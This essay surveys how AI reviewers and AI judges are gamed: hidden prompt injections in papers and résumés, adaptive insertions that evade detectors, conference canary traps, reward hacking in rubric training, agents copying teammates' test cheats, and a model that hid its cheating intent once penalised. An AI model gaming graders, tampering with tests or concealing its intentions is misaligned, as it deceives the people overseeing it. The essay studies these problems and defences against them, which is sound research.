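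An operator can also check whether hidden text affected the score. *ResumeShield* does this in its benchmark by comparing each manipulated résumé with the same résumé before the insertion. An employer doesn't have the earlier version, but could score a flagged résumé several times from its extracted text and several times from images of its pages. If the scores from the text were consistently higher, the hidden text probably helped, even if it contained no command. For a new application, the employer could just use the score from the images. The comparison would be more useful for past applications, because it could show how many decisions hidden text might have changed.

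### When submitters know the defence

Zhou and colleagues also had a model write insertions designed to avoid detection. The reviewer that searched for manipulation and scored the paper in one step caught only 24 percent of these, down from 99 percent. The average score rose to 8.11, and nine of the undetected papers received a perfect 10. The researchers didn't refine the insertions over repeated rounds, as a determined author could, or test them on the version with a separate detector, which might have caught more of them.

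In tests with adaptive submitters, published defences have generally lost much of their protection once the submitter knew how they worked. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) reports an exception, a method that favours the passages most relevant to the user's question rather than looking for attacks. It was the only defence in the paper's comparison that remained usable against a fully adaptive attacker.

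The filter was tested on question answering and software agents, where an injected command usually has little to do with the question. In hiring, an invented skill copied from the job advertisement is highly relevant, so this kind of filter would probably keep it.

None of these tools addresses a visible rewrite, which contains nothing for a filter to remove and no embedded command for the model to ignore. *ResumeShield* excludes even false claims in visible text from its scope, treating them as a matter for fact-checking. A rewrite that changes only the emphasis may not contain a false claim to check.

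## Rules, traps, audits and changes to what applicants must show

Filters miss visible rewrites, and they can't help when a reviewer pastes a paper into a private chatbot. Institutions therefore also make rules for authors and reviewers, try to catch people who break them, and ask for evidence that a chatbot can't easily produce. Researchers have hardly tested these measures against submitters who game AI reviewers. The best evidence comes from ICML, which in 2026 banned some of its reviewers from using AI and set a trap for them.

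### Where conferences draw the line for authors

Baumann and colleagues quote ICML's 2026 call for papers, which let authors use language models for writing and research. ICML threatened to desk-reject (reject without completing the review) any paper with a prompt injection. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook has similar rules. Authors may use any tool if they make sure the content is correct and original, but they may not use prompt injections or make "other attempts to manipulate reviewing".

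These rules clearly forbid hidden instructions, but not optimised writing. Baumann and colleagues conclude that paper laundering breaks no current conference policy. The NeurIPS wording seems broad enough to cover it, but elsewhere in the handbook the organisers put text adjusted to win favourable AI reviews in a "gray zone" and only warn reviewers to expect it. A rewrite that invents results, as happened in the laundering experiment, would still break the rule that content must be correct.

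A ban on optimised writing would be hard to enforce, because an honest author and a calculating one can make the same edits. NeurIPS used Pangram's detector to enforce a policy on AI use in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. It announced that it would desk-reject 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, and request evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123. But such a detector estimates whether AI wrote the text, not whether the author tuned it to an AI reviewer. An author who took a chatbot's advice but wrote every sentence by hand might well pass.

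A ban on hidden instructions is easier to justify, but it is hard to know how many authors it deters, because conference organizers know only about the injections they find.

### Barring reviewers from delegating

Text aimed at an AI reviewer has no effect if no AI reads it. The European Research Council's guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (23 March 2026), rest on the principles that reviewers must not delegate the evaluation and must keep proposals confidential.

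Under the first principle, a reviewer may not have a model summarise a proposal to avoid reading it in full, assess its methods or novelty, or draft a review for the reviewer to edit. Reviewers also may not ask a model whether a finished review has missed something important. These rules apply even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and the proposal never leaves it. Reviewers may still search for background information and have a model polish or translate their own text, if they disclose nothing confidential. They may also have a secure tool expand their bullet points into paragraphs, though the ERC prefers to receive the bullet points themselves.

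The ban on summaries matters because a slanted summary can influence a reviewer without containing a score. ICML also forbade summaries under the more permissive of its two 2026 policies, but let reviewers upload a paper to a model and ask it clarifying questions. An author could still influence the review through those answers, since the model may also have read instructions hidden in the paper.

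The ERC's guidelines contain no method for detecting violations, so they depend on reviewers' honesty.

### What ICML's ban changed

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped to organise ICML, report a randomised trial of two of the conference's reviewing policies in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

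The trial randomly assigned reviewers who had said they would accept either policy, placing 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. On the 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. The organisers also randomly moved 1,686 papers to the ban and accepted 27.0 percent of them, compared with 26.5 percent of the papers left under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer.

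This is only weak evidence that limited AI help does no harm, because the ban only partly worked. Pangram's detector classed 48 percent of a sample of the banned group's reviews as human-written, compared with 35 percent for the permissive group. If AI involvement raised a review's score by half a point, that 13-percentage-point gap would raise the average by only about 0.06 points, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial also did not identify papers that authors had tuned to AI reviewers, so a ban could have stopped some gaming without visibly changing the average.

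In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent admitted at least one forbidden use, and 14.8 percent had asked a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said the boundary was unclear. Fewer than one in ten eligible reviewers completed the survey, so these rates are uncertain. Some respondents probably also hid their AI use.

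### Two random phrases in every paper

ICML enforced the ban with canary prompts, hidden instructions that reveal when a reviewer has pasted a document into a model. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is based on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2025). For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to include both phrases in its review, then searched the submitted reviews for them. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text.

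Unlike an AI-text detector, this method needs no assumptions about how people write. A human reviewer will use some of the dictionary's phrases by chance, but is very unlikely to use both phrases that the organisers happened to pick for that paper. If a review contained eight phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they included both chosen phrases would be about 2 in a billion. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues report the same overall figure, known as the family-wise error rate.

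The organisers found that 506 reviewers had violated the ban in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews and 1.5 percent of those under the ban. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of theirs. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review other papers because they had submitted their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to these reciprocal reviewers, which presumably penalised many co-authors for reviews they had not written.

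Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap is easy to avoid and mostly catches people who upload a PDF and copy out the answer. The 506 reviewers it caught were between 4 and 5 percent of the roughly 11,000 who worked under the ban. If 22.5 percent of the rest also used a model, the trap caught roughly one in six of those who broke the rule. Many of the others may only have had a model polish their own sentences. That breaks the ban, but an author's hidden text can't affect a model that never sees the paper.

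The same test matched 2.9 percent of reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action. This was sensible because a reviewer could have picked up the phrases by asking permitted questions about the paper and then polishing the review in the same conversation.

These phrases favour nobody, unlike the demands for praise that some authors defended as traps, but both rely on chatbots obeying instructions hidden in a paper. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. A chatbot that discarded invisible text or ignored commands inside documents would protect reviewers from dishonest authors, but it would also disable the organisers' trap. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey praised the method but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

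### Objections at NeurIPS

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a poor mechanism that puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't solve the larger problems of peer review.

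Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and doing so made the hidden text visible to him. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put the text there, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it online. A reviewer who noticed the text in only one paper might never have learned that its authors hadn't added it.

The organisers told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective, and that they were telling any reviewer who noticed one not to penalise the paper. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, said that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from chatbots. Shah is hardly a neutral judge, but both sides may be right, since authors can welcome a check on careless reviewers even if some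 reviewers resent it.

Matches from the NeurIPS trap may also need to be interpreted more cautiously than ICML's. The telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted, and Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the organisers used a few common phrases in all papers, ICML's false-match calculation would not apply. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many reviewers it caught.

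### How large a penalty would audits need?

Canary prompts catch reviewers who use AI, but they don't catch submitters who cheat. To deter those submitters, an institution could have people examine a random sample of submissions, and it could punish anyone found to have cheated.

Suppose gaming raises an applicant's chance of success by 14 percentage points, as in the earlier worked example, and the institution audits 10 percent of files and catches 90 percent of the gamed files it audits. An applicant who games then has a 9 percent chance of being caught. If success is worth V to the applicant, gaming brings an average gain of 0.14V and an average loss of 0.09 times the penalty. To deter gaming, the penalty must therefore exceed 0.14V ÷ 0.09, or about 1.56V.

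Rejecting the file makes up only a small part of that penalty, because the applicant had just a 31 percent chance of success even after gaming. The table gives the penalties in multiples of V.

| Share of files audited | Total penalty needed | Penalty needed beyond rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.11 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.31 | about 0 |

A further penalty of 1.25 prizes is severe. An honest average applicant succeeds 17 percent of the time, so a ban would have to block more than seven of their submissions to have the same effect. Even that would be too little if they could send those papers elsewhere. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* partly addresses this by allowing the conference to share its list of people who have broken its rules with other conferences and journals.

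The institution could get much more from the same number of audits by checking only files that are about to succeed. If a quarter of applicants succeed, audits equal to 10 percent of all files would cover 40 percent of the winners, and each cheater caught would lose the prize. The extra penalty would then need to be worth only about 0.25 prizes.

Software can check every file for hidden text. If cheating raised an average applicant's chance of passing by 14 percentage points, catching half the cheats would reduce their success rate to about 15 percent, below that of an honest applicant. Rejecting those caught would then be enough to deter cheating. But some insertions raised scores by 2 points or more, which would give the same applicant about an 85 percent chance of passing. Even if half of those were caught, the success rate would still be above 40 percent, so the institution would need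 better detection or a further penalty.

Heavy penalties also make mistakes more serious. If a conference audited 10 percent of 20,000 honest papers and wrongly convicted 1 percent of those it checked, it would punish 20 innocent sets of authors. The calculation also assumes that people know the odds and weigh them rationally. ICML's trap was public for almost the whole review period, and hundreds of reviewers were still caught by it.

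### Auditing when nobody has broken a rule

An author who rewrites a paper to raise its AI score without breaking the rules has done nothing to be punished for, so an audit can only correct the score. Experts could score a random sample of submissions without seeing the AI scores, and the institution could use the experts' scores for those submissions. Auditing a tenth of submissions this way would, on its own, cut the average advantage from gaming only from 14 points to between 12 and 13, assuming rewriting could not raise the experts' scores.

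The sample is more useful for deciding how much to trust the AI reviewer on the other files. If experts rated papers the AI scored 8 no higher than papers it scored 7, the institution should stop treating that difference as meaningful. It could then give the AI score less weight, which Frankel and Kartik's model supports, or send more of the affected papers to human reviewers.

This would correct the scoring system but not individual papers. If an expert's score for a typical paper varies by about 1.5 points, a thousand audits would measure the average gap between human and AI scores to within roughly 0.1 points, but a single audit could not show whether one paper had gained 0.45 points. Any correction would therefore lower honest authors' scores too. The sample would also have to include rejected applications, which la Caixa no longer reviews in full.

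### Evidence that rewriting can't supply

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem suggests adding a measure that rewriting doesn't raise. For an experimental paper, this could be whether its code and data reproduce the reported results. Running the code might have exposed the invented accuracy figures in the laundering experiment, however well the paper described them.

NeurIPS encourages authors to submit their code but does not require reviewers to look at supplementary material. Some computer systems conferences have separate volunteers, mostly students and postdocs, who test the software behind a paper. SIGOPS's *The role of LLMs in academic reviewing* argues that using AI agents for this testing would take far fewer people and lose nothing, and mentions that some of these conferences are exploring the idea.

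"Loses nothing" is too optimistic, because authors write the code, its comments and its instructions, and could use any of them to address an AI agent. They could also write a program that prints the expected numbers without computing them. But the agent's task would have a clearer right answer than judging whether a paper is important, and a person could spot-check the result.

A grant proposal usually has no results to reproduce, so funders may need to question the applicant. UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would use in-person verification, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. Applicants can rehearse with a chatbot, but they can't easily use one to answer follow-up questions in the room. But interviews take time and may favour confident speakers over good researchers. They also don't help applicants whom an AI filter has already rejected.

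### Fewer applications, and lotteries

Interviews are one of eight measures that UKRI began to introduce in October. Others would reduce the reading or give it to different people. UKRI will limit applications to some calls, offer fewer but larger awards in some areas, and test having its own staff reject weak applications early. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to the same call assess one another's proposals. The remaining measures include more freedom for programme directors and a trial of scoring against several weighted criteria.

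Limits on applications can help because experts with fewer proposals to review have less need for an AI filter. But each remaining application becomes more valuable, which gives applicants more reason to polish it. Salmon (2026) makes a similar point in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* about larger grants, which raise the stakes of every application. In the audit calculation, doubling the prize would double the penalty needed to deter cheating.

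Limits on applications can also move the problem to universities. UKRI usually caps the number of applications from each institution, and one recent call allowed only one per lead organisation, so universities have to choose which proposals to submit. Salmon cites an earlier review of UKRI's methods, which warned that this shifts work to universities and that some are less experienced at selection. A university that used an AI reviewer to choose its proposals would recreate the problem where UKRI couldn't see it.

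ICML has acted against a related tactic, in which an author submits many papers that vary slightly on one theme. An author's related papers must now cite and discuss one another, and ICML may reject them if they don't.

UKRI's list does not include a partial lottery, in which a funder accepts the best applications, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. In the worked example, if the top 15 percent win outright and half of the next 20 percent win by lot, an average applicant who gains 0.45 points raises their chance from 18 to 31 percent. That is an advantage of about 13 percentage points, compared with 14 without the lottery. The lottery also lowers the average quality of the winners from 5.90 to 5.85, about as much as it fell when half the applicants gained 0.9 points by gaming.

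A wider lottery deters gaming more but selects less well. If everyone in the top half enters a draw, the advantage falls to 9 points, but the winners' average quality falls to 5.56. Lotteries therefore give up a lot of quality for the protection they offer against small gains from rewriting, though they may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as avoiding fine distinctions that reviewers can't really make.

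### Trials of AI-assisted reviewing

Some institutions are testing AI reviewers before they rely on them. In its 2026 trial, NeurIPS randomly assigned consenting reviewers to work on each paper without AI, with a language model they could use freely, or with similar help and more structured guidance. The reviewing website had the model built in and logged every exchange. Senior committee members then rated the reviews without knowing which condition they came from. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results yet.

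The logs could be especially useful for studying gaming, because researchers could look for conversations in which the model gave a paper unusually high praise and check whether the reviewer adopted its opinion. But a single official model also gives authors a clear target. NeurIPS separately offered authors an AI tool from Google for feedback on their drafts and promised not to use it in reviewing. This separation stops authors from practising on the actual reviewing system, but they could still use the tool as a surrogate.

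EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, planned a more cautious trial. Its *Call for Main Conference Papers* offered authors optional AI reviews that would play no part in any decision. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a comparison of how useful and factually accurate the reviews are. No results seem to be public yet, so the AAAI pilot that Biswas and colleagues describe is still the closest guide to what these trials may find.

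Keeping the AI reviews out of decisions protects authors while the system is unproven, but it also removes the reason to game them. UKRI's planned AI trial has the same limitation. It will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made, but few of those applicants can have written for an AI reviewer. A system could do well in either trial and become much less accurate once its scores affected decisions. To check for this, UKRI could have a model rewrite some of the old applications for a higher score and see how many would move from rejection to funding.

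The REVAS tool gives authors almost no way to influence it, because it reads reviews instead of papers. A reviewer pastes in the weaknesses section of a draft review, and the tool points out comments that are vague or hard to verify. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) reports that it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews and that the revised reviews scored better. Those scores came from REVAS itself, so reviewers may partly have learned to write what it scores highly.

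## AI systems optimised against AI judges

An author who wants to please an AI reviewer can test a few dozen drafts. AI developers do something similar on a far larger scale. They have a second model, an AI judge, score a model's answers, and they use the scores to decide which answers to keep or how to train the model further. AI judges are most useful where no simple check exists. A program can test whether code runs correctly but not whether a medical explanation is accurate and complete, and people can't read every answer that a training run produces.

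### Selecting answers and training on scores

The simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The experiment that rewrote abstracts used a version of this, keeping the best abstract from each round.

Paper laundering affects one paper at a time, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The judge scores the model's answers, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After thousands of these adjustments, a habit that raises the score can appear in everything the model writes, including answers that no judge will see.

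Neither method requires the model to intend to deceive anyone, or even to know that there is a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random error. If a judge slightly overrates long answers, the answers that happen to be longer get higher scores, and selection or training then favours length. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simpler case, in which the program learning a boat-racing game was too simple to have intended to cheat. It got points for hitting targets, so it circled to hit the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

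Random error alone makes the selected answer look better than it is. If true quality and the judge's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier worked example, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above the average answer but be only 1.25 points better. Quality still rises with the score. It can fall only if the judge's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual.

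### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an AI judge. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" model as a stand-in for human opinion. They trained much smaller judges to predict which of two answers the gold model would choose, then optimised a language model against one of these judges and tracked both scores. The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

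They measured the amount of optimisation by how far it moved the model's answers from the original ones, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

If d is the square root of this distance, the improvement in the gold score follows d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the judge. The gain, ad, grows in proportion to d, but the loss, bd², grows with its square, so the gold score peaks when d is a/(2b) and returns to its starting point when d is a/b. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.3, to show the shape of the curve.

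| Answers per question (n) | Distance (nats) | d | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | +0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | +0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | +0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | +0.16 |

With these values, a developer who generated 1,000 answers per question would do worse than one who generated 16, while using more than 60 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, then checked it with up to 60,000.

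Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(a − b log d), but moved the model much further for the same gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate judge.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The problem was smaller with larger judges. Encouragingly, a larger language model did not exploit the judge more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

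A developer can also retrain the judge on fresh ratings as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into k such stages adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so every doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. Retraining this way doesn't remove the effect of random error.

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's scores as correct, so their results leave out the mistakes people make when they rate answers. Their language models were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

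### Training against a written rubric

Many newer judges are language models that grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A rubric for a question about headaches might award points for naming warning signs and for advising when to see a doctor. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the same answers but did not influence training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, while the stronger judge agreed on 92 percent of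 both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

Some wrong credits would appear without any gaming, because a model's answers vary from one test to the next. Once real improvement slows, these chance changes make up a larger share of the new credits, which could explain part of the rise. But chance alone would not have raised the weak judge's overall score, which rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with doctor-written criteria, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had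 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

In a third of the cases where credit was wrongly given, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that the panel may share some of these weaknesses.

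The rubrics were also incomplete, so even perfect marking would not have solved the problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it compared the answers without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

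About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false claim. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also reports that models learn to pad their answers to satisfy criteria about completeness. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards including things, so some of the stronger run's gains on it may reflect the same bias.

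The comparison without a rubric is not conclusive either, since AI judges made it and may simply have disliked long answers. A comparison of the two sets of answers by doctors would be better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once, so they can't say how much results vary between runs.

Some remedies look useful. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't tune its answers to a fixed list. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. The method raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another, and narrowed the gap between the two judges' scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training.

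Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They measured how differently the model answered with and without the rubric in its instructions. This difference shrank at first during training, but with the weak judge it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this sign to stop training before the answers got worse.

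### AI-written papers scored by AI

AI can now write research papers as well as review them. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes systems that produce complete manuscripts, such as AI Scientist and Zochi. It also simulates a research community in which AI reviewers judge papers that AI has written or revised.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could get fabricated research accepted by AI reviewers. The agent wrote papers without running any real experiments, relying on persuasive presentation. Panels of AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of them.

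The 82 percent is the highest rate they report, and AI reviewers are often lenient anyway, as in Verma's experiment. It therefore shows that fabricated papers could succeed, but not that they did better than honest ones.

Jiang and colleagues found that AI reviewers frequently raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. In Zhou and colleagues' test, DeepSeek sometimes did the same with hidden instructions. A developer who trained a model using only a judge's score would discard these warnings and reward the fabrication. The warnings would be useful if a serious concern blocked the reward until someone had checked it, although the model might then learn to write fabrications that raised fewer concerns.

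### Copying a teammate's cheat

AI agents can also learn from one another how to get past a check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

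When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated without having seen an example.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents cheated too. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, which could recognise the cheat when reviewing but still cheated about a third of the time when doing the work. Authors who copied hidden prompts from other papers may have learned similarly,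 by seeing a method without knowing whether it had worked.

Vaid suggests that agents took the "accepted" label as permission and learned from the record a method that worked. The second explanation may limit how far the results apply elsewhere, because honest code could never pass in these experiments and cheating was the only way to succeed. In most real work an honest solution exists, so agents may have less reason to copy a bad one.

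Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the difference between companies may depend on the task. In teams whose records had no labels, a warning from an honest agent cut cheats from 54 of 84 to 18. After a cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

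Vaid did not train any of the models, so the experiments don't show a lasting change. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Training a model on accepted work that contains such cheats might make the habit permanent, but Vaid leaves that question open.

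### Models that learn what the grader wants

In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can't stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) links the warning to the way developers train AI, which rewards a high score instead of real help, and reports that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

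Padding an answer to satisfy a rubric is far less serious than seizing power. Such gaming would be much more worrying if training gave models a general habit of working out what their grader rewards and doing it, regardless of what their developers intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

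Late in training, the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

The 87 percent is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it more dishonest. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, though perhaps only for as long as it expected a grader to be watching. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

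Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently in many ways, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it suggests the habit isn't inevitable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help explain the difference.

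Developers also seem to be reducing cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if the models behave the same way outside tests, but a model that had become better at recognising tests would produce the same result. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known cheats to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

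### Applicants and trained models compared

Evidence from papers and résumés is only a partial guide to AI systems in training. The table's last column shows the direction in which it is likely to mislead.

| | Human applicant | Model in training | What the human evidence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | A few drafts, or dozens with software | Tens of thousands or more | Understates the problem |
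| Access to the judge | Usually only a surrogate model | The judge itself | Understates it |
| Penalties | Rejection, fines, bans, lost reputation | A lower reward when the judge catches it | Understates it |
| Independent checks | A few human reviewers | Stronger judges, hidden tests, repeated trials | Overstates it, if developers use them |
| Whether anyone learns the true quality | Rarely for papers, sometimes for hires | Often for code and mathematics, rarely for open-ended work | Overstates it for checkable work, understates it for work beyond human experts |

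Yang and colleagues' rewriting system had at most eight rounds per paper. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run went through 12,519 questions five times, which gave the model more than 60,000 chances to learn what the judge rewarded. But more attempts can also make a model better at its actual task, as training did in Gao and colleagues' experiment before the gold score began to fall.

Training rewards a model using the AI judge's own scores, so the model gets the full benefit of exploiting that judge's weaknesses. An author who practises on a surrogate loses some of this benefit where the surrogate differs from the actual reviewer. The model loses the benefit when a developer tests it with a different judge that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

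Fear of a ban or a fine probably deters some authors from hiding text in their papers, so the known cases understate how often submitters with no reputation to lose would do it. A developer can penalise a model thousands of times for cheating, which no conference could do to an author, but the penalties discourage only the cheating that the judge detects. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention.

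Developers have a large advantage over conferences in checking. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, compare saved versions and return to one from before the quality fell. Conference reviewers see a finished paper once and know little about how the author produced it. But the developers' advantage helps little if nobody pays for the checks, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak judges remain common partly because they are cheap.

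Developers can often check whether an answer in code or mathematics is right, although Vaid's faulty tests show that the check can be wrong too. For a medical explanation or a research plan, they are in much the same position as a conference. Experts can at least find a planted error in a paper or notice an invented result. If AI systems produce work that no expert can assess, developers will lose that check as well.

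## Oversight methods that expect the overseen party to argue its case

Researchers have proposed several ways for people to judge AI work that they can't fully check. Most of these methods assume that a system will make the best case it can for its answer, so they add an opponent, a critic, a second judge or an inspector. The main experiments used questions with known answers instead of documents tuned to an AI judge, so any estimate of how well the methods would handle hidden instructions, self-praise or favourable rewriting is partly a guess.

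### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. For example, if one system claims that a long program is safe, its opponent only has to point to a line that leaks passwords, and the judge can check that line without reading the rest.

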